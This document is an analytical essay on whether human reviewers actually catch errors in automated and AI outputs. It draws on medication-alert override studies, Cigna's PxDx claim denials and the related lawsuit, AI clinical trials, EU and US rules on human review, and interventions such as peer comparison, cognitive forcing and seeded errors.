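No one is harmed when a participant misses an error in a vignette, so participants have less reason to check the advice than they would with real patients. But rejecting the advice also has almost no consequences for them, and they know that researchers are studying their decisions. It is hard to say whether these differences make doctors perform better or worse than they would in a clinic.

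The AI systems are also dated. Qazi's trial and the Spanish simulation both used GPT-4o, and much stronger models are now available. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder to notice, because developers and users tend to find the obvious ones first. Errors that researchers write into a chatbot's answers may also be easier to spot than the chatbot's own, or harder if the researchers took care to make them plausible. A hospital that wants to know how often its clinicians catch AI errors would have to measure this with the model it uses.

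The experiments are also short. The doctors in Qazi's experiment had 75 minutes with the recommendations, and the radiologists in the mammography experiment had only 10 correct suggestions from which to learn to trust the system. A reviewer who has approved thousands of good drafts has had far more time to get out of the habit of checking and perhaps, as Bainbridge warned, to lose the skill needed to do it.

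## Deployed systems: approval records, clinical trials and legal cases

Hospital doctors have received automated advice in the form of medication alerts for years. When a doctor orders a drug, software checks the order against facts such as the patient's age, allergies, kidney function and other drugs, and warns of possible problems. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts.

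### Why doctors dismiss most medication alerts

An override rate of 90% could mean that doctors are ignoring a safety system, or that the system mostly raises false alarms. Finding out which requires reading the patients' charts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reports such a review of 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged whether each alert was relevant to the patient and whether the doctor had responded appropriately.

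| | Doctor overrode the alert | Doctor followed the alert | Panel could not judge the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alerts (28) | 15 | 13 | 0 |
| Irrelevant alerts (354) | 340 | 8 | 6 |

The panel considered 92% of the doctors' responses appropriate, yet the doctors overrode more than half of the relevant alerts. Both figures are possible because so few alerts were relevant.

If each alert counts as an output awaiting approval, the doctors' detection rate was 0.96, their false-rejection rate was 0.54 and their scrutiny score was 0.42. Doctors who overrode the same number of alerts at random would have dismissed 26 of the 28 relevant alerts instead of 15. So these doctors were filtering the alerts, although with only 28 relevant ones the score has a margin of error of about 0.2. The figures do not represent all of the hospital's alerts, because the researchers chose 20 types that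 doctors often overrode. The panel members, judging independently, agreed only modestly on which responses were appropriate.

The study also found that the software's log overstated how often doctors took its advice. The log showed that doctors had followed 182 of the 382 alerts. But in at least 155 of those 182 cases, the charts showed that a doctor had ordered the same drug again within 48 hours.

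Doctors' stated reasons for an override are nearly as hard to interpret. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts about drug interactions. The most common reasons were that the doctor would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%). Either reason is good only if the doctor then follows through.

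In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%, and for drug interactions from 0% to 95%. All five studies that examined harm to patients linked inappropriate overrides to more harm. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how this can happen even when most overrides are appropriate. After enough false alarms, doctors override alerts out of habit and miss the ones that could prevent harm.

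Doctors override some kinds of alert less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined alerts about patients whose genes make them break down certain painkillers slowly. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%). They overrode 30% of the alerts for patients with the slowest breakdown and 39% for those with a milder form, as one would hope. The published counts imply that they overrode 60% of alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but only 4% when the patient had not. Earlier use is some evidence that a patient tolerates a drug, but it may also make doctors reluctant to reconsider an earlier decision.

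In another Saudi system, described in *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, doctors overrode only 22% to 29% of alerts, depending on where they saw the patient. The low rate might reflect better alerts or more obedient doctors. A doctor who follows an irrelevant alert can deprive a patient of a needed drug.

### Cigna's one-second reviews

Dismissing an alert is usually the easiest option for a doctor, but at the US health insurer Cigna it was easier to approve the computer's output, which was a refusal to pay.

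In 2023, ProPublica described a Cigna process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks each bill against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. If the patient's diagnosis is on the list, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, who signs the denial. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average pace. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign off 50 claims.

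The process made it worthwhile to deny some small claims. Former executives told ProPublica that Cigna had paid many of these claims because an ordinary denial, which a nurse and a medical director both review, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 the company considered adding a test of the nervous system to the PxDx list. It estimated that it would deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. These denials made financial sense only if the doctors' review cost very little.

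One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test, which had confirmed that the patient, Nick van Terheyden, had a deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no previous deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the file and found that the test had been medically necessary. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

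Cigna replied that the story was "riddled with factual errors". It said that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that 94% of the claims are paid automatically, and that medical directors review claims whose codes do not match. According to Cigna, the review happens after treatment, so nobody is refused care, and a physician whose claim is denied can resubmit it with a corrected code. The company also says the process is simple sorting that involves no algorithm or artificial intelligence.

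Some of this is persuasive. If a clinic typed the wrong code, sending the bill back is reasonable, and a doctor has little to add. But the 94% describes the claims that no doctor needed to see, and the reply gives no other figure for how long doctors spend on the rest. Whether PxDx counts as AI also doesn't affect the quality of the review, since a doctor can sign a lookup table's output unread as easily as a language model's.

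Nobody has published the share of these denials that were wrong. Cigna's list may be medically sound in most cases, so most of the denials may have been correct even though the doctors contributed nothing to them.

### The lawsuit against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that PxDx satisfied this requirement because the company's medical directors could approve or deny each claim. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that Cigna's reading would allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (quoted in Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial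 lawsuit*).

California law also allows only a licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" to deny care as medically unnecessary. The law does not mention review time, but Drozd reasoned that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm, let alone make the decision themselves.

At this stage of a case, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. The ruling also went partly in Cigna's favor. Three of the six plaintiffs could not pursue their complaints about PxDx, because Cigna provided evidence that it had not used the process on their claims and they had none to the contrary. Courthouse News reports that Drozd also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money.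 In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions had violated federal benefits law.

The case has moved slowly. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) reports that another plaintiff left in August 2026, leaving two. It proposes that the parties argue between October 2026 and March 2027 about whether those two can represent other patients. The court had earlier set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar suit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

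### Approving the actions and code of AI agents

Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission to act. Many of these requests concern harmless steps, such as running a test, so a careful user would also approve most of them.

Anthropic also reported that new users let the agent run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. This could be better or worse oversight, depending on how many serious mistakes they catch, which these figures do not measure.

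Developers can be much stricter about code. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, 16 experienced programmers working on projects they knew well accepted fewer than 44% of an AI's suggestions. That rate is out of date because the AI models of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, but the trial still shows that reviewers reject much of the output when it is often poor and they can judge it.

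*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that this ability will not last, because overseeing agents makes people worse at it. An agent produces plans, commands and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. After many requests for permission, users stop paying attention to what they are approving, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". They rely on shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent will do what its plan says or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. They also gradually lose the skills they need to spot a mistake, as Bainbridge warned. The paper adds that developers train AI systems on human feedback, so careless feedback could reinforce those systems' errors.

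This position paper does not measure how many errors users catch before and after months of working with an agent. Its evidence includes older research on automation, studies of people writing essays with AI, and programmers' accounts of their own work. Its criticism of shortcuts also seems too broad. Running tests is a good way to check code with little effort, as long as the tests cover the behavior that matters. Tests offer much less protection if the agent also wrote them, since the code and the tests may rest on the same wrong interpretation of the task.

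The paper's observation that experts rely too much on AI, especially when the work is slightly outside their field, is more troubling for checkpoints. One example is an experienced programmer using an agent to write in an unfamiliar language.

### Doctors who did not seem to copy a chatbot

A clinical trial in China had more encouraging results. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a hospital specialist. PreA writes a report for the specialist with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. They randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use PreA alone, to use it with help from staff or not to use it. The 111 specialists received a report on each patient who had used PreA. For the other patients, they received only age and sex.

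Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report from the PreA chatbot. Their consultations averaged 3.1 minutes with patients who had used PreA alone and 4.4 minutes with patients who had not used it. If the doctors were saving time by adopting the chatbot's conclusions, their notes on the two groups might have differed. The researchers tried to classify the notes by whether the patient had used PreA and did no better than chance. They also found no significant differences in the doctors' history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

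Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence that the doctors would have caught the chatbot's mistakes. If PreA was wrong about 5% of patients and the doctors followed it every time, the other 95% of notes could have been what the doctors would have written without it, and the classifier would probably have detected nothing.

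When doctors recorded a diagnosis, it matched PreA's at least 92% of the time. Across all cases, the diagnoses matched in 66.7% and disagreed in no more than 5.7%, and in the rest the doctor recorded no diagnosis. The trial cannot show how much of this agreement was independent, because there were no PreA reports on the patients in the comparison group. The simulation with Spanish family doctors could separate independent agreement from agreement influenced by the assistant, because the assistant also made suggestions that the doctors did not see.

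Copying might not have been bad, either. Where a doctor's notes agreed with PreA's report or were blank, experts rated the report higher. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features, so the suggestions probably influenced at least some diagnoses.

Unlike Cigna's medical directors, the specialists also had several minutes with the patient. A doctor who skims a report in 15 seconds can still discover that it is wrong by asking the patient a question.

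### A screening trial and an abandoned stethoscope

Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the full results of a Swedish trial in which about 106,000 women had mammograms. For half of them, two radiologists read each scan, as is usual in Europe. For the others, an AI system estimated the risk of cancer, and high-risk scans generally went to two radiologists and the rest to one. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

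Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI reduced the number of readings by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These results are consistent with the experiments in which wrong suggestions caused radiologists to make mistakes. Radiologists in Sweden may well have made some mistakes by following the AI too, but its correct advice more than made up for them. The AI also directed the second radiologist's time to where it would help most, which is similar to checking only the treatment plans of patients with kidney disease when most of the errors are in those plans.

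The trial measured the whole arrangement, so it cannot show how often radiologists corrected the AI. But it has a great advantage over the records from Seoul and Cigna, because the researchers could count many of the missed cancers without asking a panel for its opinion. When screening misses a cancer, the woman often develops symptoms and gets a diagnosis before her next mammogram.

In the TRICORDER trial in Britain, researchers gave general practices an AI stethoscope that checks for signs of heart failure, irregular heartbeats and valve disease, but many of the practices stopped using it. Leaving a tool unused keeps doctors from deferring to its mistakes, but also from benefiting from it. If such a device doubled the chance of detecting heart failure from 20% to 40%, but doctors used it on only 5% of patients with the disease, overall detection would rise only from 20% to 21%.

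In an ordinary clinic, staff may not use an AI tool that takes an extra minute. Trials that pay people to consider the AI's advice don't detect this kind of failure.

### What review times and approval rates can prove

Most organizations have records of how long reviewers took and what they decided, but no panel to read the files and no later diagnosis to reveal mistakes. With these records, an organization can sometimes prove that a review is failing, but not that it is working.

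A very short average review time limits how many cases can have received a real review. Suppose that opening a patient's file and reading the relevant part takes at least a minute. If the average is 1.2 seconds, at most 2% of cases (1.2 ÷ 60), or 6,000 of 300,000 denials, can have received a minute's attention, even if the doctors spent no time on the others. In general, the share of cases reviewed for at least a given time cannot exceed the average time divided by that given time.

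A long review time does not prove that the reviewer evaluated the output, since a reviewer can keep a file open for ten minutes without reading it. A short review can be adequate if the check is easy or the reviewer has another source of information, as the specialists in the PreA trial did.

Approval rates reveal little about any one reviewer unless someone knows how often the system errs, but comparing reviewers can reveal more. Suppose a clinic distributes AI drafts at random between two doctors, and one rejects 1% while the other rejects 10%. Both receive about the same share of faulty drafts. Whatever that share is, the two doctors' rates of wrong decisions must add up to at least 9 percentage points. The stricter doctor may be catching errors that the other misses, or rejecting good drafts, and the comparison does not show which.

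Appeals provide another partial answer. If 5% of patients appeal a denial and 80% of them win, then at least 4% of all denials were wrong, assuming the appeals were decided correctly. Another 1% were right, and nobody examined the remaining 95%, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 4% to 99%. The 80% rate cannot be assumed to hold for denials that were not appealed, because patients who appeal probably have stronger cases.

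A better method is to draw a random sample of closed cases and have experts judge them without knowing what the reviewer decided. This takes much longer than reading a log, and the result is less reliable when the experts disagree. In Park's study, agreement about the doctors' responses was only fair, so another panel might have found a quite different number of inappropriate ones.

### What the law counts as human review

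A law that requires a human to be involved in a decision could specify that the reviewer must have the authority to change it, the competence to judge it or enough time to do so. The law could also require evidence that reviewers catch errors.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". Under guidance from EU data protection regulators, a decision still counts as solely automated if the human involvement is only a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidance sets no minimum review time and includes no test of whether reviewers catch mistakes.

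In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed a loophole in the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how the agency had scored her. SCHUFA argued that only the lender made a decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

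After the judgment, a person's nominal final approval offers less legal protection. But the legal test is how much people rely on a score, not whether that reliance is justified. A lender who checked carefully and agreed with a highly accurate score 99% of the time could look much like one who never checked.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Under Article 26, organizations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support could include enough time for review, but the Act does not explicitly require it. The Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate but sets no accuracy standard for the people who oversee them.

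These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices.

Several US states have passed laws about AI in health insurance. Since January 2025, California has prohibited insurers from letting an AI tool deny care on grounds of medical necessity. A competent licensed professional must make that decision after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Maryland requires insurers to review the performance of their AI tools at least quarterly.

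| Rule | Authority | Competence | Time | Measured results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, with regulators' guidance | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SCHUFA judgment | Depends on how strongly people rely on the score | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Not explicitly | For the system only |
| California | Yes | Yes | No | For the tool only |
| Arizona | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The state laws apply to denials, so insurers can still approve claims automatically. This makes sense if the aim is to protect patients from losing care, and it spares doctors from signing millions of approvals that nobody disputes. However, the laws have a large gap because federal law mostly prevents states from regulating employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves.

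None of these rules would reliably distinguish a doctor who catches 80% of errors from an equally qualified one who catches 5%. Lawmakers could add a minimum review time, which regulators could verify from logs. This would have ruled out reviews of 1.2 seconds, but a reviewer can satisfy it by waiting. Lawmakers could also require insurers to test reviewers with known errors. Those tests would be harder to pass without reviewing carefully, but insurers would have an incentive to choose errors that are easy to find.

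## Trials that change the reviewer's routine or incentives

A doctor who could find a wrong dose but doesn't look, or who finds it and signs anyway, needs a different remedy from one who cannot judge the plan at all. More training may do little for the first kind of doctor. Most doctors who prescribe antibiotics for colds already know the drugs don't work, and doctors in Qazi's trial accepted wrong diagnoses despite 20 hours of training in AI. Researchers have instead tried changing the order in which reviewers work, or what they gain or lose by approving.

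| Remedy | What it changes for the reviewer | Where researchers or organizations have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest alternatives to the drug | Lowers the refusal cost | Antibiotics |
| Require a written reason for a doubtful approval | Makes approving harder, so refusing is easier by comparison | Antibiotics |
| Compare reviewers with their peers | Raises the reviewer's own loss from a wrong approval | Antibiotics |
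| Send warning letters | Raises the reviewer's own loss from a wrong approval | An antipsychotic drug |
| Make reviewers answer before they see the AI's advice | Makes some of the checking effort unavoidable | AI advice, with mixed results |
| Insert seeded errors | Makes errors more common and misses visible | Airport security; for AI review, mainly in theory |

### Justifications and peer comparison

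Daniella Meeker and colleagues published the best-known trial of this kind in *JAMA* in 2016. They wanted to reduce antibiotic prescribing for bronchitis, flu and other respiratory infections that don't warrant antibiotics. They randomly assigned 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles to one or more of three interventions, or to none, for 18 months. All the clinicians received education about the guidelines.

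With "accountable justification", clinicians who ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections had to write a reason that would appear in the patient's record. With "peer comparison", clinicians received a monthly email comparing their rate of inappropriate prescribing with the rates of the best performers. With "suggested alternatives", the electronic record displayed other treatments when a clinician ordered an antibiotic.

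Inappropriate prescribing fell in every group, including the control group. It fell significantly further with justifications and with peer comparison, but not with suggested alternatives. A systematic review, *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, reports that justifications reduced it by an extra 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1).

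The researchers then switched everything off and watched for another year. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* gives the rates of inappropriate prescribing:

| | When the interventions ended | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

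Some clinicians received more than one intervention, so the rate in any one row may partly reflect the other interventions. This may be why suggested alternatives look effective in the table even though the trial found no significant benefit from them.

The gap between the justification group and the control group shrank from 8.1 percentage points to 1.6, mostly because the justification group relapsed and partly because the control group kept improving. Only the peer comparison group still did significantly better than the controls. The researchers suggest that clinicians quickly noticed when the justification prompts vanished from their screens, whereas the peer comparison emails may have made careful prescribing part of how they saw themselves. Debra Goff, a pharmacist who was not involved in the study, attributed the peer comparison group's lasting improvement to competitiveness and shame.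 An organization that relies on justification prompts should expect to keep them in place.

*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, an earlier pilot of the same interventions, shows how a before-and-after comparison can mislead. The antibiotic prescribing rate for infections that don't call for antibiotics fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, but none of the three interventions had a significant effect on it. A clinic that had introduced a justification box and only compared the two years would have attributed a drop of almost 80% to the box. The pilot was too small, however, to show that the interventions had no effect.

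### Why a justification may not work for AI drafts

When a patient has a cold, the doctor only has to weigh the trouble of refusing against the discomfort of giving in, and having to type a justification into the record may be enough to make the doctor refuse.

With the arthritis plan, the doctor doesn't yet know whether anything is wrong. If each approval requires a justification that takes j minutes to write, checking pays when

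e × d × (L − r + j) > c

In the original example, the expected saving from a check was 5.7 minutes. Requiring a two-minute justification raises it only to 5.72, because the doctor avoids writing one only when the check finds an error, which happens once in 100 plans. The doctor spends two minutes justifying nearly every other plan. Writing the reason might prompt some doctors to read more closely, but others would copy the AI's rationale.

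Meeker's system could also require a justification only for doubtful prescriptions, because the diagnosis showed which ones were doubtful. If a hospital had an equally reliable rule for identifying wrong AI drafts, it could apply that rule directly to the drafts. A less reliable rule could still be useful. For instance, the hospital might require a justification only when a plan includes a drug that is risky for patients with kidney disease.

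Peer comparison faces a similar problem, since a clinic can rank doctors fairly only if it knows which of their approvals were wrong.

### Warning letters about quetiapine

Doctors often give the antipsychotic quetiapine to people with dementia to calm agitation, although regulators have not approved it for that purpose and studies have linked such drugs to falls, strokes and deaths. In 2015, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, identified 5,055 primary care clinicians who were among its heaviest prescribers of the drug. It sent a random half of them three letters over six months, warning that their prescribing was high compared with their peers' and that Medicare was reviewing it. The other half received letters about an unrelated regulation.

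The first evaluation found that prescribing fell substantially for at least two years. Harnisch, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Physician Antipsychotic Overprescribing Letters and Cognitive, Behavioral, and Physical Health Outcomes*, asked what happened to patients with dementia. They followed patients in nursing homes and in the community until the end of 2018:

| Per 90-day period | Nursing home | Community |
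|---|---|---|
| Days of quetiapine, control group | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Effect of the letters on days of quetiapine | −0.7 (−6.7%) | −1.5 (−14.8%) |
| Effect on share receiving any quetiapine | −0.6 points | −1.6 points |
| Effect on share with a hospital stay | −0.3 points (not significant) | 0.0 points |
| Effect on share who died | 0.0 points | −0.1 points |

In the community, the reduction lasted throughout the study, nearly four years. In nursing homes it faded after about a year and a half, perhaps because the homes also influence prescribing or because their residents had more severe symptoms. Doctors did not measurably replace quetiapine with other antipsychotics.

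The letters did not tell doctors which patients should stop taking the drug, so doctors worried about an investigation could have withdrawn it from patients it was helping. Harnisch and colleagues found no significant worsening in cognition, agitation, depression or hospital use, and concluded that the letters were unlikely to have done harm.

The nursing home results are less reassuring than they sound because the letters reduced the share of residents receiving quetiapine by only 0.6 percentage points. Even if every resident taken off the drug had become agitated as a result, agitation among all residents would have risen by 0.6 points, which is below the confidence interval's upper limit of 0.8. The community results are more informative. The letters took 1.6% of patients off the drug, and the upper limit for extra hospital stays is 0.3 points, so at most about one in five of those patients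 could have had an additional period with a hospital stay because of the change.

The small drop in deaths in the community was statistically significant, but it was one of many secondary outcomes, and the researchers did not correct for testing so many. If stopping quetiapine caused the whole drop, the risk of death in a 90-day period would have fallen by about 6 percentage points among the patients concerned. The average risk in the control group was only 4.2%, so chance probably explains part of the drop.

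An earlier Medicare letter campaign about controlled substances had no detectable effect on prescribing. Harnisch and colleagues suggest that the quetiapine letters may have worked because their wording was stronger. The quetiapine letters also went only to extreme prescribers, whose numbers already gave some reason for suspicion, whereas a high approval rate for AI drafts would not by itself.

### Making reviewers answer first

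Making reviewers answer first is one form of cognitive forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where it included checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought cognitive forcing to prominence in research on AI. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of cases it chose to replace an ingredient that wasn't the main source of carbohydrates. The analysis covered 199 people recruited online, each of whom tried two versions of the task.

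Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others were given one of three forms of cognitive forcing, in which they had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer by themselves first and then decide whether to change their answer.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: chose the right ingredient to replace | 49% | 8% | 27% |
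| AI wrong: chose the AI's ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| All questions: chose the right ingredient to replace | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing clearly helped when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than those who never saw its advice. The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting.

Forcing did not improve overall accuracy, which suggests that people also rejected more good advice. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, about 72% chose the right ingredient if they saw the suggestion immediately, compared with 67% under forcing. That five-point loss could be due to chance. If it is real, the gain on wrong suggestions roughly offsets it when a quarter of suggestions are wrong. If only 2% were wrong, forcing would lower overall accuracy by 4 to 5 points.

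People found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked or trusted a design more also tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong, so an organization that chose its review software based on reviewers' preferences might well choose badly.

Later results are mixed. In the skin-disease study in *Nature Medicine*, physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own, which supports making them answer first. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

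### The heart-sound trial

The most direct test on medical reviewers also had the most discouraging result. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers call them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. Half saw the AI's verdict before they listened. The other half listened and recorded an answer and their confidence in it before seeing the verdict, and could then change their answer.

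The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also showed the visual display of sound from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where those who had answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had seen the AI first. The published spread of scores gives a 95% confidence interval for this difference from about 2 points in favor of answering first to 27 points against it. This is good evidence that answering first did not help much in that block, but not that it does harm.

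Participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer were about as accurate in their first answers at the end as at the beginning. The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, so its answer contradicted every correct first answer. These participants' final accuracy was lower than their unassisted accuracy because they gave up correct answers, not because they lacked ability.

Given what they had heard about the AI, this was reasonable. Suppose a doctor classifies 75% of heart sounds correctly alone, believes the AI is 96% accurate, and assumes their mistakes are unrelated. The doctor would expect the AI alone to be right in 24% of cases (0.96 × 0.25) and to be the only one right in 3% (0.04 × 0.75). So when they disagree, the doctor should expect the AI to be right eight times out of nine. Answering first reveals the disagreement but gives the doctor no new evidence about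 who is right.

In the meal experiment, the AI's explanation listed the ingredients it had recognized, so a participant who had already noticed the rice in the photograph could see that the AI had missed it. In the heart-sound trial, the AI gave only a verdict, and participants could do little except listen again. Cognitive forcing may therefore work mainly when a reviewer who has started thinking can easily settle a disagreement with the AI.

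Schlicker and colleagues offer a related explanation. Participants seem to have taken their growing number of disagreements with the AI as a sign of their own failings. As the AI got worse, their confidence in their first answers fell, although those answers did not get worse, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when the researchers asked about changes in the system.

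A hospital could have noticed the failure by counting how often the doctor and the AI disagreed. In the same example, the doctor would disagree with a 96% accurate AI about 27% of the time, and with an AI that is always wrong 75% of the time. If the AI were 96% accurate, seven or more disagreements in ten recordings would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Recording the doctor's answer first may therefore help the organization even when it doesn't help the doctor with the case at hand. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions across many cases.

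The trial is limited because the AI deteriorated much faster than most real systems would, and the participants had no patient to examine. The researchers also cannot separate the effect of the AI's errors in the last block from that of the mismatched display.

### When the doctor or the AI goes first

Answering first might still be worthwhile if it had no drawbacks when the AI's advice is good. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 US physicians and a customized version of GPT-4. In one group, the AI analyzed each written case before the doctor did. In the other, doctors wrote their own answers first, then pasted them into the system along with the case. In both groups, the AI could summarize where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, with criticisms of each diagnosis.

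| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources only | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant overall. But doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Among doctors who wrote their own answer first, reviewing the AI's answer raised scores on these parts in 36% of cases and lowered them in 8%.

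Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's output, so their trial mostly measured how well doctors used good advice. The results are compatible with the idea that seeing the AI's answer first makes people follow it more, because following a system that scores 87% is usually right.

The trial also found that the doctor's answers influenced the AI's, a problem that a study of heart sounds could not have revealed. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's own analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. This happened even though the researchers had told the AI to disregard the doctor's answers. A doctor who mistakes this agreement for an independent second opinion will become more confident for no good reason. An organization that wants reviewers to answer first should store their answers where the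 AI cannot read them.

Even under supervision, 6 of the 43 doctors assigned to answer before seeing the AI's output did not follow the procedure in every case. Some pasted in the case without their own answers. Those who did follow it took about a minute and a half (roughly 15%) longer per case than the doctors who saw the AI's output first. That delay is tolerable for a diagnosis, but writing a full arthritis plan first would take 30 minutes and use up the time the AI saves. A clinic would have to ask the doctor to write down something shorter first, such as the highest dose they would accept for this patient.

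### Seeded errors

An airport security officer may examine X-rays of luggage for years without seeing a bomb, and people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Airports address this with threat image projection, in which software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. After the officer flags the bag or misses the threat, the software reveals that the threat was artificial. This keeps officers familiar with dangerous objects and gives them feedback that their real work almost never provides. The airport can also use the results to calculate each officer's detection rate.

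The same method could help with AI outputs, and Neely would add thresholds at which the machine has to defer. But realistic errors are harder to produce for a treatment plan than for a suitcase. A picture of a gun looks suspicious in almost any bag, but whether a dose is wrong depends on the patient, so someone with medical knowledge has to read the record and write a plausible mistake. Reviewers may also learn to recognize the style of the inserted errors, which airports have to guard against too.

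Relatively few seeded errors are enough to identify a very weak reviewer. Suppose a clinic wants to distinguish doctors who catch 50% of errors from doctors who catch 80%. It could give each doctor 20 seeded errors and set a pass mark of 14. A doctor with a true detection rate of 50% would pass about 6% of the time, and one with a rate of 80% would fail about 9% of the time.

Other comparisons need more:

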